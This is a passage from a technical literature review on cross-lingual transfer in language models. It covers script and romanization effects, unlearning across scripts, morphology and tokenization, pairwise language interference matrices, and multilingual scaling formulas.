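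The two results differ less than they seem to. In the smallest models of Zhang and colleagues, IPA raised the average inference score by only 1.1 points. Miletić and colleagues trained each model once, so random variation could easily have hidden a difference of that size. They also used far less text, about 1 GB. The transcriptions differed too, because Zhang and colleagues removed the marks for stress, vowel length and nasal vowels, which roughly doubled the overlap between languages. No one has tested these explanations separately.

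Miletić and colleagues did not include romanized text, so their study doesn't measure the gap between IPA and romanization. That gap may partly reflect the quality of the tools, since programs that transcribe sounds make more mistakes in some languages than in others. A new language can also contain IPA symbols that the model has never seen. In addition, IPA transcribes some words differently that romanization writes the same way, such as *hotel*, which is /otel/ in Spanish and /howtel/ in English.

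### What romanization loses

Romanization discards information, and the amount depends on the script and the romanization program. Uroman, the romanizer used in most of these studies, removes accents, so Spanish *está* ("is") becomes *esta* ("this"). It also removes tone marks in Vietnamese, where *ma*, *má* and *mà* are different words. Pinyin, the standard romanization of Chinese, keeps the tones but still merges characters that sound alike, such as 是 ("to be"), 事 ("matter") and 市 ("city"), which are all *shì*. In Japanese text, Uroman gives Chinese characters their Mandarin readings, so 自由 ("freedom") becomes *ziyou* instead of *jiyū*.

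In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) measured the performance lost through romanization, using masked models with 149 million parameters. For each of six languages, they pretrained a separate model on each written form of the same documents, then averaged the scores over five tasks. UConv, a second romanizer, keeps more accents and tones.

| Language | Native script | Uroman | UConv |
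|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Japanese | 74.9 | 71.7 | 73.6 |

Vietnamese scored 82.0 in its normal spelling and 81.9 without tone marks. The model can apparently work out which *ma* is meant from the surrounding words. Chinese and Japanese lost more on tasks that label individual words or characters than on tasks that classify whole sentences, which fits this explanation.

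Romanization could also cause interference, since it makes unrelated words from different languages share tokens. To test this, Ebing and colleagues trained one model on six languages in their native scripts and another on the same languages in romanized text. Training on six languages instead of one lowered scores in Arabic, Hindi and Russian by 2.8 to 3.4 points in native script and by 3.4 to 4.2 points in romanized text. The extra loss with romanized text is smaller than the variation between fine-tuning runs, and they conclude there is no evidence of interference from the shared tokens, but a small effect is still possible.

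A romanizer designed for one language family might lose less information than a universal one. *Universal or Language-Family-Specific Script Unification for Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Zijie Zhang, 2026) compares Uroman with the Common Turkic Script, an alphabet of 34 Latin letters, on 11 Turkic languages. Uroman merges Turkish *ı* and *i*, so *kır* ("countryside") and *kir* ("dirt") become the same word. The Common Turkic Script keeps them distinct. It also writes Kazakh *ы* as *ı*, because the Kazakh and Turkish vowels often come from the same ancestral vowel.

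On name finding, the two alphabets performed about equally (an F1 of 0.825 for Uroman and 0.824 for the Turkic alphabet). On part-of-speech tagging, Uroman did better in Azerbaijani (77.2% against 74.4%), and the Turkic alphabet did better in Uyghur (76.7% against 65.3% when the tagger had no Uyghur training data). In both languages, the test words shared more character sequences with the other languages' training text under the better alphabet. Merging letters can therefore help transfer even when it erases real distinctions. But the study used fastText, an older method that builds word representations directly from character sequences, so overlap probably matters less for models with learned tokenizers than these results suggest.

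A model that only classifies text can work entirely in Latin letters, but a chatbot has to answer in a script its users read. Converting its output back to that script is hard because some different words are spelled the same in Latin letters.

### A fact removed in one script

Experiments on unlearning, the deliberate removal of facts from a model, are a rare test of forgetting in which only the script changes and the language stays the same. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), by Tyler Lizzo and Larry Heck, used questions and answers about invented authors, translated into several languages. The Hindi and Chinese translations came in both native script and a romanized version.

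Their measure, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the model after removal with a reference model that never learned the facts. A value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting, because the test can't tell the two models apart. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report these values for two models after removing a tenth of the facts in English:

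| Language of the test questions | Llama 3 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The facts stayed removed when the questions were in romanized Hindi, but not when the same questions were in Devanagari. The models' general ability in Hindi, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by similar amounts in both scripts (0.12 and 0.13 in Llama 3). The removal therefore affected Devanagari too, but erased the facts less successfully there.

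The results in the reverse direction fit the idea that romanized Hindi is closer to English inside these models. In Llama 3, removing the facts in romanized Hindi also removed them in English (0.112), while removing them in Devanagari did not (0.002). Shared tokens are a plausible cause, but the experiment did not vary them separately. A threshold also makes the contrast look sharper than it is, since 0.174 and 0.040 fall on opposite sides of it but were not compared directly. The results come from a single removal method applied to invented facts.

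*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides further evidence of the effect, using two other methods. In each of 16 runs, facts were removed using Hindi questions in either Devanagari or Latin script, and the model was then tested on questions in both scripts. The answers were always in Devanagari. The loss on the answers rose more when the test questions were in the script used for removal, by 6.05 with one method and 8.26 with the other. Deliberate removal differs from forgetting when a model trains on a new language, so these results may not predict how much Hindi a model would lose in each script after further training in English.

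## Morphology and the difficulty of separating it from tokenization

Researchers can change a text's script without changing its language, but they can't change its morphology without also changing its tokens. A language model receives whatever pieces the tokenizer produces, not stems and endings as such, so an apparent effect of morphology may be an effect of tokenization. Most of the research also concerns how well a model learns a single language, and few experiments test whether two languages with similar morphology help each other.

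### One word cut into morphemes and tokens

The Turkish word *arabaları* means "the cars" when the cars are the object of a verb. The table shows the morphemes in this word and its English equivalent, then two of the ways a tokenizer might split them.

| Division | Turkish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Morphemes | araba + lar + ı (car, plural, object) | the + car + s |
| Possible tokens | araba + ları | the + cars |
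| Other possible tokens | arabalar + ı | the + car + s |

With the tokens *araba* and *ları*, the model has one embedding for "plural" and "object" together, and it must learn from examples that *ları* is related to *lar*. It must also learn that *ları* is the same pair of endings as the *leri* of *evleri* ("the houses"), with different vowels, because the token numbers don't connect them. The English token *cars* also combines a root and its ending, but the word is common enough for a model to learn it whole. As Arnett and Bergen (2024) note in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, a single Turkish root can have millions of forms, and most of them are too rare to learn whole.

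### Three explanations for a gap

Arnett and Bergen compared how well language models perform on agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, and fusional ones, among which they count English. They mostly measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Across 1,989 small monolingual models covering 252 languages, with matching numbers of training tokens, models performed worse on agglutinative languages, even after a regression accounted for language family. They then tested three possible causes.

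One possible explanation for why language models do worse on agglutinative languages is that tokenizers cut words in the wrong places. A test in 22 languages measured how often tokenizers put a boundary at a known morpheme boundary, skipping words that stayed whole. The tokenizers matched 66.3% of the boundaries in agglutinative languages and 53.3% in fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The scores also had no significant correlation with perplexity.

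Another possible cause was inefficient tokenization. The same translated sentences took 3.5% more tokens in agglutinative languages, but needing more tokens was not associated with higher perplexity. Arnett and Bergen also measured how evenly each tokenizer used its vocabulary, which accounted for about 3% of the variance in perplexity, compared with 10% for morphological type.

The last was the amount of training text. Languages differ in their byte premium, the number of bytes a text takes relative to its English translation. Arnett and Bergen used Goldfish, a newer set of monolingual models trained on proportionally more bytes of text for languages with a higher premium. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that no language is harder to model because of its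 morphological type and that the gap comes from differences in the amount of data.

This conclusion is stronger than the result allows. A gap of 8% remained, and a test that narrowly misses significance does not show that there is no difference.

### What else changed between the tests

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) re-examined all three tests in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. They list six things that such a study has to control: the choice of languages, how it groups them, the tokenization algorithm, the size of the vocabulary relative to the data, the kind of text, and the measure of performance. Several of these changed between Arnett and Bergen's tests. Only three languages appeared in all of them. The Goldfish tokenizers had larger vocabularies than the earlier ones (50,000 tokens rather than 32,000) and learned from more text. Any of these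 changes could have narrowed the gap. To isolate the byte premium, Poelman and colleagues suggest training two models of the same language with the same tokenizer, design and test text, and scaling the training data of only one.

They also object that the boundary score checks only the boundary between the stem and its endings and does not penalize extra cuts. A tokenizer that splits *gathered* into eight letters gets a perfect score, as does one that cuts *arabaları* into *araba* and *ları*, although it misses the boundary between the two endings. When Poelman and colleagues counted every boundary in 13 languages and penalized wrong cuts, the F1 ranged from 25 to 56 in the three agglutinative languages and from 16 to 43 in the ten fusional ones. Boundaries between endings were usually harder to find than those after the stem. In Hungarian words with at least three morphemes, the tokenizer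 found 71% of the boundaries after the stem but only 44% of those between endings.

Their most general objection is to comparing perplexity across languages at all. Suppose a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, and an English model has 22 on *Do you know how to play chess* and 18 on *Can you play chess*. Both translations are correct, so the translator's choice decides which model looks better.

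Byte premiums may also reflect morphology. Long words with many endings take more bytes to write, so giving languages with such words more text may compensate for their morphology instead of showing that morphology doesn't matter.

### Counting what can come next

Poelman and colleagues suggest another reason why agglutinative languages may be hard for next-word models: after a given token, more continuations are possible. They measure this within words, without relying on labels such as "agglutinative". One measure, accessor variety, counts the different tokens that occur next to a token. The other describes how evenly those neighbours are distributed:

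efficiency = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of cases in which a particular token comes next, and n is the smaller of the number of cases counted and the number of possible neighbours. Suppose *araba* occurs eight times and is followed four times by *lar*, twice by *yı* and once each by *da* and *m*. Its variety is 4 and its efficiency is 1.75/3, or 0.58. If *gather* also occurs eight times, four times before *ed* and four times before *ing*, its variety is 2 and its efficiency is 0.33.

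The table gives averages for the same speeches from the European Parliament in several languages.

| Language | Type | Variety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | fusional | 2.1 | 0.16 |
| German | fusional | 4.0 | 0.26 |
| Lithuanian | fusional | 6.3 | 0.34 |
| Hungarian | agglutinative | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | agglutinative | 7.1 | 0.37 |
| Estonian | agglutinative | 6.3 | 0.40 |

Lithuanian's value is much closer to Finnish's than to English's, which a comparison of two group averages would hide. The three agglutinative languages are all Uralic, so we can't separate the effects of morphological type and ancestry in these figures. In a wider sample of 63 languages, based on web text, agglutinative languages also ranked highest and isolating ones lowest. Poelman and colleagues did not test whether higher values go with higher perplexity, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

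### The tokenizer's algorithm

If the main problem were badly placed boundaries, cutting words into morphemes first should help whatever the tokenizer. Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, tested this with 72 small BERT models in Telugu, which is agglutinative, Hindi and English. They compared byte-pair encoding with Unigram, an algorithm that starts from a very large vocabulary and repeatedly removes the tokens that contribute least to predicting the text. For some models they first divided the words with Morfessor, a program that finds recurring word parts statistically, or with a morphological analyser. These are the average scores on the Telugu tasks with the largest vocabulary:

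| Division before tokenizing | Byte-pair encoding | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 77.3 |
| Morfessor | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| Morphological analyser | 65.6 | 74.3 |

Switching algorithms raised scores by 8 to 12 points, while dividing words first added at most 1.5 and lowered the Unigram scores. Better agreement with morpheme boundaries predicted better tagging, name finding and parsing after controlling for the algorithm, but that analysis covered only 18 tokenizer variants. Vemula and colleagues could not explain Unigram's lead. Plain byte-pair encoding did no better than reading single characters (65.7), which is surprisingly poor for such a widely used method, so the size of Unigram's lead may be specific to these small models.

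In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models to split text into tokens while learning to predict it. The split of the English word *reaping* changed from *rea + ping* to *reap + ing* and stayed that way. For the Tamil word *vakuttu* ("having divided"), the model found the correct split, *vaku + ttu*, early in training but later settled on *va + kutt + u*. The best tokens for predicting text therefore need not be morphemes, even in an agglutinative language.

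### Case endings and word order in altered English

Two older studies varied morphology directly by adding invented endings to English. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, used recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. They attached *-kar* to singular subjects, *-kin* to singular objects, and other endings to plural ones. Given a sentence without its verb, the network had to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. In the versions with flexible word order, each sentence had one of the six possible orders of subject, object and verb, chosen at random.

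| Version of English | Accuracy on subject | Accuracy on object |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object, no case endings | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Flexible order, no case endings | 88.6% | 74.1% |
| Flexible order, endings for number only | 96.0% | 86.1% |
| Flexible order, endings for number and role | 99.2% | 98.7% |

Case endings more than made up for the loss of a fixed word order. Part of this gain comes from the task, because only the main nouns of subjects and objects carried the endings. An ending therefore both identified the right noun and showed whether it was singular or plural. Ravfogel and colleagues also gave the network the character sequences inside each word, so the ending was always in its input. A model with a learned tokenizer might receive the ending and part of the stem as a single token.

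In *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021) trained transformers to translate altered English into French. With 1.9 million sentence pairs, word order and case endings hardly affected the overall quality score, which was 37.8 for fixed orders, 37.5 for random order and 37.3 for random order with case endings. They mattered more for sentences such as *The president thanks the minister*, in which swapping subject and object gives another plausible sentence. On these, a score for correct word order in the translation was 97.6 for fixed orders, 74.1 for random order and 98.1 for random order with case endings.

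With 100,000 sentence pairs, the versions with free order and case endings did much worse than the fixed-order version on these sentences. With 10,000 pairs, translation was worse with case endings than without them. English with a fixed order and the same endings did better than English with a free order, so the endings were only part of the difficulty. Shuffling experiments by Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that endings may also do little to protect a model from disorder in real languages.

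Bisazza and colleagues also compared three kinds of endings. The first had separate markers for role and number, as in agglutinative languages. The second combined both in one ending, as in fusional languages, and the third had three sets of combined endings, each for a different group of words. On ordinary text, none of the three was consistently harder to translate. On the sentences with reversible roles, more complex endings led to worse translations when training data were scarce. This comparison separates the type of morphology from subject matter, vocabulary and language family better than any comparison of real languages, but the invented systems marked only number and three roles, whereas Finnish has about 15 cases.

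### Direct tests of transfer

These results all concern how hard a language is to model or translate, which need not predict transfer, as Dufter and Schütze showed with reversed text. Very few studies directly test whether shared morphology aids transfer, and none of those described below isolates its effect. In their survey, Shani and colleagues name word order and vocabulary overlap among the predictors of transfer but cite no experiment that varies morphology alone.

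Bankula and Bankula (2025), in *Cross-Linguistic Transfer in Multilingual NLP*, fine-tuned XLM-R on individual languages and reported that fusional and agglutinative languages transfer better within their families than isolating ones. They describe the task as part-of-speech tagging, but the data are labeled for names. The low figure for isolating languages depends heavily on Chinese, where even a model fine-tuned on Chinese scored 0.12, which suggests a fault in the test. Their scores also do not show that sharing a morphological type is enough for good transfer. On Turkish, which is agglutinative, models fine-tuned on Hungarian and Finnish scored 0.76 and 0.72, but those fine-tuned on German (0.68) and Spanish (0.65) beat those fine-tuned on Kazakh (0.52) and Tamil (0.49). Kazakh and Tamil are both agglutinative, and Kazakh is also related to Turkish.

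In *Tokenization and Morphological Fidelity in Uralic NLP*, Xu and Kim (2026) trained part-of-speech taggers first on Finnish or Estonian, then on Hungarian or North Sámi. With byte-pair encoding and Unigram, every score was the same whichever source language was used; accuracy on Hungarian with byte-pair encoding, for example, was 80.96% after either. The source language therefore seems to have contributed nothing to these taggers. A third tokenizer, which favours tokens that occur in both languages, raised accuracy by about 4 points on Hungarian and 3 to 4 on North Sámi. The gain was no larger for North Sámi, although it is much more closely related to Finnish and Estonian than Hungarian is.

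*One Model to Rule them all* (2017) tested a network on producing inflected words, a task that depends directly on morphology. It reports that the network learned the task better when its training included another language from the same group, and attributes this to similar morphology. But related languages such as Norwegian and Danish also share much of their vocabulary and spelling, which would help with the same task.

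Large collections of grammatical features do not isolate the effect of morphology either. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) used such features to predict an existing matrix of transfer scores for 24 languages. For languages left out of the fitting, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real scores, compared with 0.62 for a model without those features. That difference is too small to establish with so few languages, and even a clear advantage could be attributed only to the features as a group. The Basque study by Zubillaga and colleagues did include a separate term for morphology, but morphology was hard to distinguish from word order in the languages it used.

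None of these experiments measured forgetting. Xu and Kim came closest, since they trained their taggers on one language and then another, but they compared accuracy only in the second.

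## Training one model on each pair of languages

To find out whether English text makes a model better or worse at German, researchers can pretrain one model on German alone and another on German mixed with English, then compare the two on German. This measures the effect of joint training directly, but the effect is hard to attribute to a single feature because real languages differ in several ways at once. Repeating the comparison for every pair in a large set of languages also shows how much the effect depends on the particular pair and how much on one of the two languages.

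### Early experiments and gradient conflict

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, pretrained eight-layer masked models on Wikipedia text in Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, training one model on each language alone and another on each language mixed with English. They fine-tuned and tested each model in the same language. Adding English lowered the average F1 from 86.9 to 84.7 in named entity recognition and from 62.0 to 58.6 in question answering. Earlier researchers had found such losses mainly in languages with plenty of text, but the largest drop in named entity recognition was in Telugu (from 82.1 to 76.2), which had only 300,000 sentences. Swahili, with 200,000, improved by a point.

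When Wang and colleagues cut the French and Russian text to 100,000 sentences each, adding English helped. The score for French name finding rose from 81.7 to 83.2. They suggest that a model trained on so little text starts to memorize it, and that text in a second language counteracts this.

They also compared English name finding, which scored 78.6 in the model that also learned French and 75.8 in the one that also learned Russian, and concluded that more distant languages interfere more. But French and Russian also differ in script, and two languages are too few to separate the causes. Cutting the French or Russian text to 100,000 sentences hardly changed the English scores, which were then 78.4 and 75.9.

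To explain the interference, Wang and colleagues compared gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. With g_A and g_B as the gradients for a batch of text in each language:

cosine similarity = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ × ‖g_B‖)

A small gradient descent step on A changes the loss on B by about −η(g_A · g_B), where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the losses on A and B. If the product is negative, the loss on B rises, which researchers call a gradient conflict. Gradients from two batches of English text were the most similar, followed by those from French and English, then Arabic and English. Early in training, the similarity was negative for both French and English and Arabic and English.

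Conflicting gradients do not necessarily do harm. Joint training follows the sum of the two gradients, which changes the loss on B by about −η(‖g_B‖² + g_A · g_B). If the gradients have the same length, this change is never positive, so the loss on B does not rise, though it falls more slowly than it would if B were trained alone. *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022) reports that a model trained by meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly from few examples, performed better on average than a conventionally trained one, although its training had 13% more conflicts.

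Wang and colleagues then gave each language its own copy of the feedforward layers, the part of the network that processes each token separately. This recovered most of the loss in name finding (86.5, against 86.9 for the monolingual models), but zero-shot transfer from English fell from 57.4 to 13.8. Part of the drop probably occurred because fine-tuning in English does not update the other language's feedforward layers. Even so, the result illustrates that interference is hard to remove because transfer depends on the same shared parameters.

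Adding Marathi, which is related to Hindi, to a Hindi–English model did not improve its name finding after fine-tuning in Hindi (88.3 without Marathi, 87.8 with it), but it raised the score for zero-shot English-to-Hindi transfer from 61.4 to 63.5.

### Ten added languages at a time

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, extended the comparison to 252 target languages, using next-word models with at most 45 million parameters. They trained 1,989 monolingual models and 8,454 that also learned from ten other languages, either similar or dissimilar to the target. They expressed each result as the amount of monolingual text that would have produced the same loss. They added the other languages' text without reducing the target text, so a shortage of target text cannot explain a worse result, as it can when a bilingual model trains for the same number of steps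 as a monolingual one.

Adding a billion tokens from similar languages helped a language with a million tokens of its own about as much as adding 22% more text in that language. For a language with a billion tokens of its own, the same addition hurt about as much as removing 63% of its text. The largest gain was equivalent to adding 33% more text, and the largest loss was equivalent to removing over 85%. Chang and colleagues attribute the losses to limited model capacity, which is plausible for models this small.

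The gains depended mainly on how similar the added languages were to the target language in syntax, and vocabulary overlap contributed little beyond that. Two design choices may have favoured this result. Chang and colleagues chose the added languages by a combined score for syntax, location and shared tokens, so the three varied together. They also used different tokenizers for the target text and the added text, so a word that occurs in both languages could be split into different tokens, which would reduce the benefit of sharing it.

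### Every pair among 83 languages

Alastruey and colleagues trained 3,403 bilingual models, one for every pair of 83 languages, plus a monolingual model for each language. To limit the computation and make interference easier to see, they used masked models with only two layers and a million sentences per language. They measured loss on one set of sentences translated into all 83 languages.

Adding a second language raised the loss in every case except one, where Croatian slightly helped Bosnian. These are nearly the same language, so Croatian text is almost as useful for learning Bosnian as more Bosnian would be. Some of the rise elsewhere comes from halving the amount of text in the target language, as the comparison of score formulas showed. That reduction affects every pair about equally, so the differences between pairs are more informative than the average.

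The team averaged the scores by script and by family. Languages that share a script interfered less with each other, but languages that share a family did not. This is weaker evidence against an effect of relatedness than it appears, because some of these families use many scripts. The 12 Indo-Aryan languages in the grid use seven scripts, and the four South Dravidian languages each use a different one. The script averages can also reflect family, since all four Devanagari languages are Indo-Aryan, and the Hebrew script is represented by only two languages, Hebrew and Yiddish. Separate averages for pairs that share both script and family, only one, or neither would be more informative.

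Germanic and Semitic languages lost little when the model learned a second language, while Celtic and Turkic languages lost more. Low-resource languages caused more interference and suffered more from it, although every language had the same number of sentences. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the text in these languages is of lower quality, but they did not measure this.

They then tested whether the scores predict anything about larger models by training 24-layer models on up to 20 million sentences per language and measuring accuracy in intent classification. Each of the last two columns in the table is an average over two partner languages.

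| Target language | Trained alone | With a low-interference partner | With a high-interference partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.8 | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Burmese | 52.9 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| Dutch | 44.6 | 43.5 | 41.6 |

The ranking from the two-layer models held for all three targets. Greek's low-interference partners were Kurdish and Malagasy, and its high-interference partners were Tamil and Malayalam. None of the four uses the Greek script, so script cannot explain the difference.

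Adding four languages instead of one lowered Greek's score to 36.4 with the low-interference group and 36.2 with the high-interference group. The choice of group changed the score by 0.3 points, while adding either group lowered it by more than nine. Part of that drop must come from the fixed training length, since Greek's share of the training shrinks as languages are added.

### The ATLAS matrix

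Longpre and colleagues ran 774 experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They used 2-billion-parameter models for their 38-by-38 matrix of transfer scores between languages. They measured the scores directly only among English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, and estimated the rest.

| | Interference matrix | ATLAS matrix |
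|---|---|---|
| Languages | 83 | 38 |
| Models | two layers | 2 billion parameters |
| Scores measured directly | all | 80 of 1,444 |
| Effect of adding a language | negative in all but one case | positive for some pairs, negative on average |
| Pairs that share a script | less interference | less interference |
| Pairs that share a family | no clear difference | less interference, but a smaller effect than script |
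| Agreement between the two directions | asymmetric | correlation of −0.11 |

Related languages helped each other most, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. In the main version of the matrix, English was among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. The effect was about equal in both directions between French and Spanish and between Russian and Ukrainian, but very unequal between Chinese and Farsi and between Russian and Vietnamese.

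The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Although the paper calls its plotted scores "normalized", they seem not to have been rescaled to an average of zero, which would have made these means hard to interpret. The formula only divides by the monolingual model's token count, the appendix describes standardizing the inputs to the estimation model but not the scores, and the average score for the 24 languages in the later reanalysis by Harmsen and colleagues is −0.31. On the original scale, a score of −0.23 means that the bilingual model needs 2.23 × 42 = 93.7 billion tokens. Of these, 46.8 billion are in the target language, about 12% more than the monolingual model uses. A score of −0.39 means about 20% more, so sharing a script would reduce the target-language text needed by around 7%.

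Longpre and colleagues report that the effects of script and family are statistically significant (p < 0.001) and propose that shared tokens are a main cause of transfer. However, the estimated scores are not independent, so the p-values overstate the certainty. Each estimate comes from four inputs: how much the model's loss in the source language falls when it trains on that language, the same figure for the target language, the difference between the two, and the change in the target's loss after training on the source. Only the last is measured separately for each pair. The difference also changes sign when source and target are swapped, which may add to the asymmetry in the scores. The models that Zhang and colleagues pretrained on romanized text are a more direct test of the role of tokens.

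In the ATLAS runs, scores also rose with model size, mostly for pairs with interference. Pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese gained only slightly. The gap between good and bad pairs appeared early in training and then stayed about the same. The two-layer models may have shown almost no positive transfer because of their small size, although the two studies also used different baselines, text and kinds of scores.

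### A few poor source languages

Harmsen and colleagues reanalysed 24 of the ATLAS languages and reported each one's average score as a source for the other 23. English has the highest average, near zero, followed by Hebrew at −0.07. Most of the others lie between −0.11 and −0.23, but five are far lower: Korean (−0.75), Japanese (−0.85), Welsh (−0.88), Chinese (−1.09) and Pashto (−1.22).

These five languages could produce most of the apparent effect of script. If every pair got the average score of its source language, whatever the target, pairs that share a script would average about −0.20 and the others about −0.35, nearly the same gap as Longpre and colleagues found in the full matrix. This happens because Chinese, Japanese and Korean are each the only language in the set with its script, so all their bad scores count as scores for pairs with different scripts. Having no partner in its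 script could itself make a language a poor source, but Hebrew, Greek and Marathi also have no such partner among the 24 languages, and they are good or ordinary sources.

Script can therefore shift an average and still say little about a single score. Each score has parts that belong to the source language, the target language and the pair:

score(A → B) = m + s_A + t_B + p_AB

Here m is the overall average, s_A is how much A helps other languages in general, t_B is how much B benefits from other languages in general, and p_AB is the effect specific to the pair. Whether two languages share a script doesn't depend on the direction of transfer, so it can directly affect only p. In the list above, s has a standard deviation of about 0.34, so the scores as a whole vary at least that much. A gap of 0.16 between two equally large groups then gives a correlation of at most 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.34, or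 about 0.24, which accounts for less than 6% of the variance. When Harmsen and colleagues fitted all pairs, script difference alone accounted for 5% of the variance. For held-out languages, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.14 with the scores.

The formula also suggests how transfer in the two directions can be slightly negatively correlated. If p is the same both ways, this can happen only when good sources tend to gain little from other languages. English fits this pattern, since Longpre and colleagues found that it benefits less from transfer than other languages do.

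It is uncertain why the five sources do so badly. In the interference matrix, Japanese, Kurdish and Chinese in both its scripts had unusually high average losses across the models that included them, and Alastruey and colleagues left them out of the averages by script and family. They mention data quality, poor tokenizer coverage and different numbers of tokens per sentence as possible causes. A language that is hard to learn may leave less of the model's capacity for its partner. Scarce text could explain Pashto's poor result, although Swahili, with only 770 million tokens in the ATLAS dataset, is an ordinary source (−0.18).

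The two grids also differ on Welsh. Alastruey and colleagues name it as a language that does little harm to its partners, but it is one of the worst sources in ATLAS. The ATLAS score for Welsh is an estimate from sequential training, so it may partly reflect forgetting. Longpre and colleagues tested only two of the five poor sources, Chinese and Japanese, in joint training.

Both teams suggest that data quality makes some languages better partners than others. Harmsen and colleagues tried to remove this influence by subtracting the part of each score that they could predict from the number of Wikipedia articles, script, ancestry and location. English then fell from first place to eleventh, behind languages such as Marathi, Filipino and Hebrew. But the model they used for this could not predict scores for held-out languages, so the new ranking does not show that English came first because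 of the quality of its data.

### Predicting the scores from grammar

The small lead Harmsen and colleagues found for predictions from grammar databases depends on how they set up the test. They read the scores off the published image to one decimal place, but random errors of that size barely changed their results. A data file, Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026), is also public. The test included only languages with enough entries in Grambank, which excluded Spanish and German.

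Their predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were 387 features of each language from Grambank and WALS. In each of 24 rounds they left out one language, fitted the forest to the pairs without it and predicted the pairs with it. A control instead used each language's script, family, branch of the family, region and number of Wikipedia articles.

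| Predictor | Correlation with the scores |
|---|---|
| Grammar databases | 0.705 |
| Control without grammar | 0.620 |
| Script match only | 0.138 |
| Grammar databases, settings chosen separately in each round | 0.580 |
| Control, settings chosen separately in each round | 0.571 |
| Grammar databases, both languages new | 0.405 |

The 95% interval for the difference between 0.705 and 0.620 runs from −0.11 to 0.41, so the test does not show that either predictor is better. The lead also almost disappeared when the researchers chose the forest's settings without using the left-out language.

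The design helps any predictor that can recognize individual languages. In about half of the test pairs, only the target is new, and the forest was trained on the source with 22 other targets. It can learn that Pashto is a poor source without using anything about Pashto grammar, because a set of 387 features is enough to identify a language. When both languages are new, the forest can't do this, and the correlation falls to 0.405.

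Other checks fit this explanation. When Harmsen and colleagues shuffled the WALS features so that each language had another's entries, the average correlation rose from 0.705 to 0.751. The 25 most important features overlapped by only 7% between rounds, compared with about 3% by chance, so the results do not show which features matter. The features are also not all grammatical, since WALS records writing systems and the origin of the word for tea.

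Harmsen and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from grammar rather than script or family, because predictions stayed about as accurate when they left out all languages with one script or from one family. This shows that the forest isn't just relying on whether two languages share a script. But with so few languages, adding a single one can change the results substantially. Adding Telugu, Thai and Indonesian raised the correlation for pairs of new languages from 0.405 to 0.514, and then adding Central Kurdish, which has few entries in Grambank, reduced it to about zero.

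### The cost of adding languages

Pairs do not show how interference grows when a model learns dozens of languages. Longpre and colleagues trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each, and fitted this formula to the loss in one target language:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the target language. L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training text become, and A, B, α and β are constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity. With φ = 0.11, it grows by 54% when K goes from 1 to 50. The last term is the loss due to limited text, and with ψ = −0.04 it shrinks by 14% over the same range. Adding languages therefore uses up capacity but slightly reduces the text needed in each language.

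According to Longpre and colleagues, a developer who doubles the number of languages can keep the loss constant by making the model 1.18 times as large and using 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before. Computation grows by a factor of 1.96, almost in proportion to the number of languages.

The formula includes the number of languages, K, but not which languages they are. K is 4 both for a mixture of German, Spanish, French and Portuguese and for a mixture of Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. The larger mixtures also contain more scripts and more languages with little text, so part of the penalty that the formula attributes to the number of languages may come from differences between the languages or from the quality of their data.

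## Teaching small models one language after another

Developers often take a model that already handles English and train it further on another language, so the order of the languages may matter as well as their differences. Small models trained from scratch are useful for studying order, because researchers control how much text the model gets in each language and when. Many researchers call the first language the L1 and the second the L2, as in research on people. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023), for example, used speech addressed to children as the L1 text.

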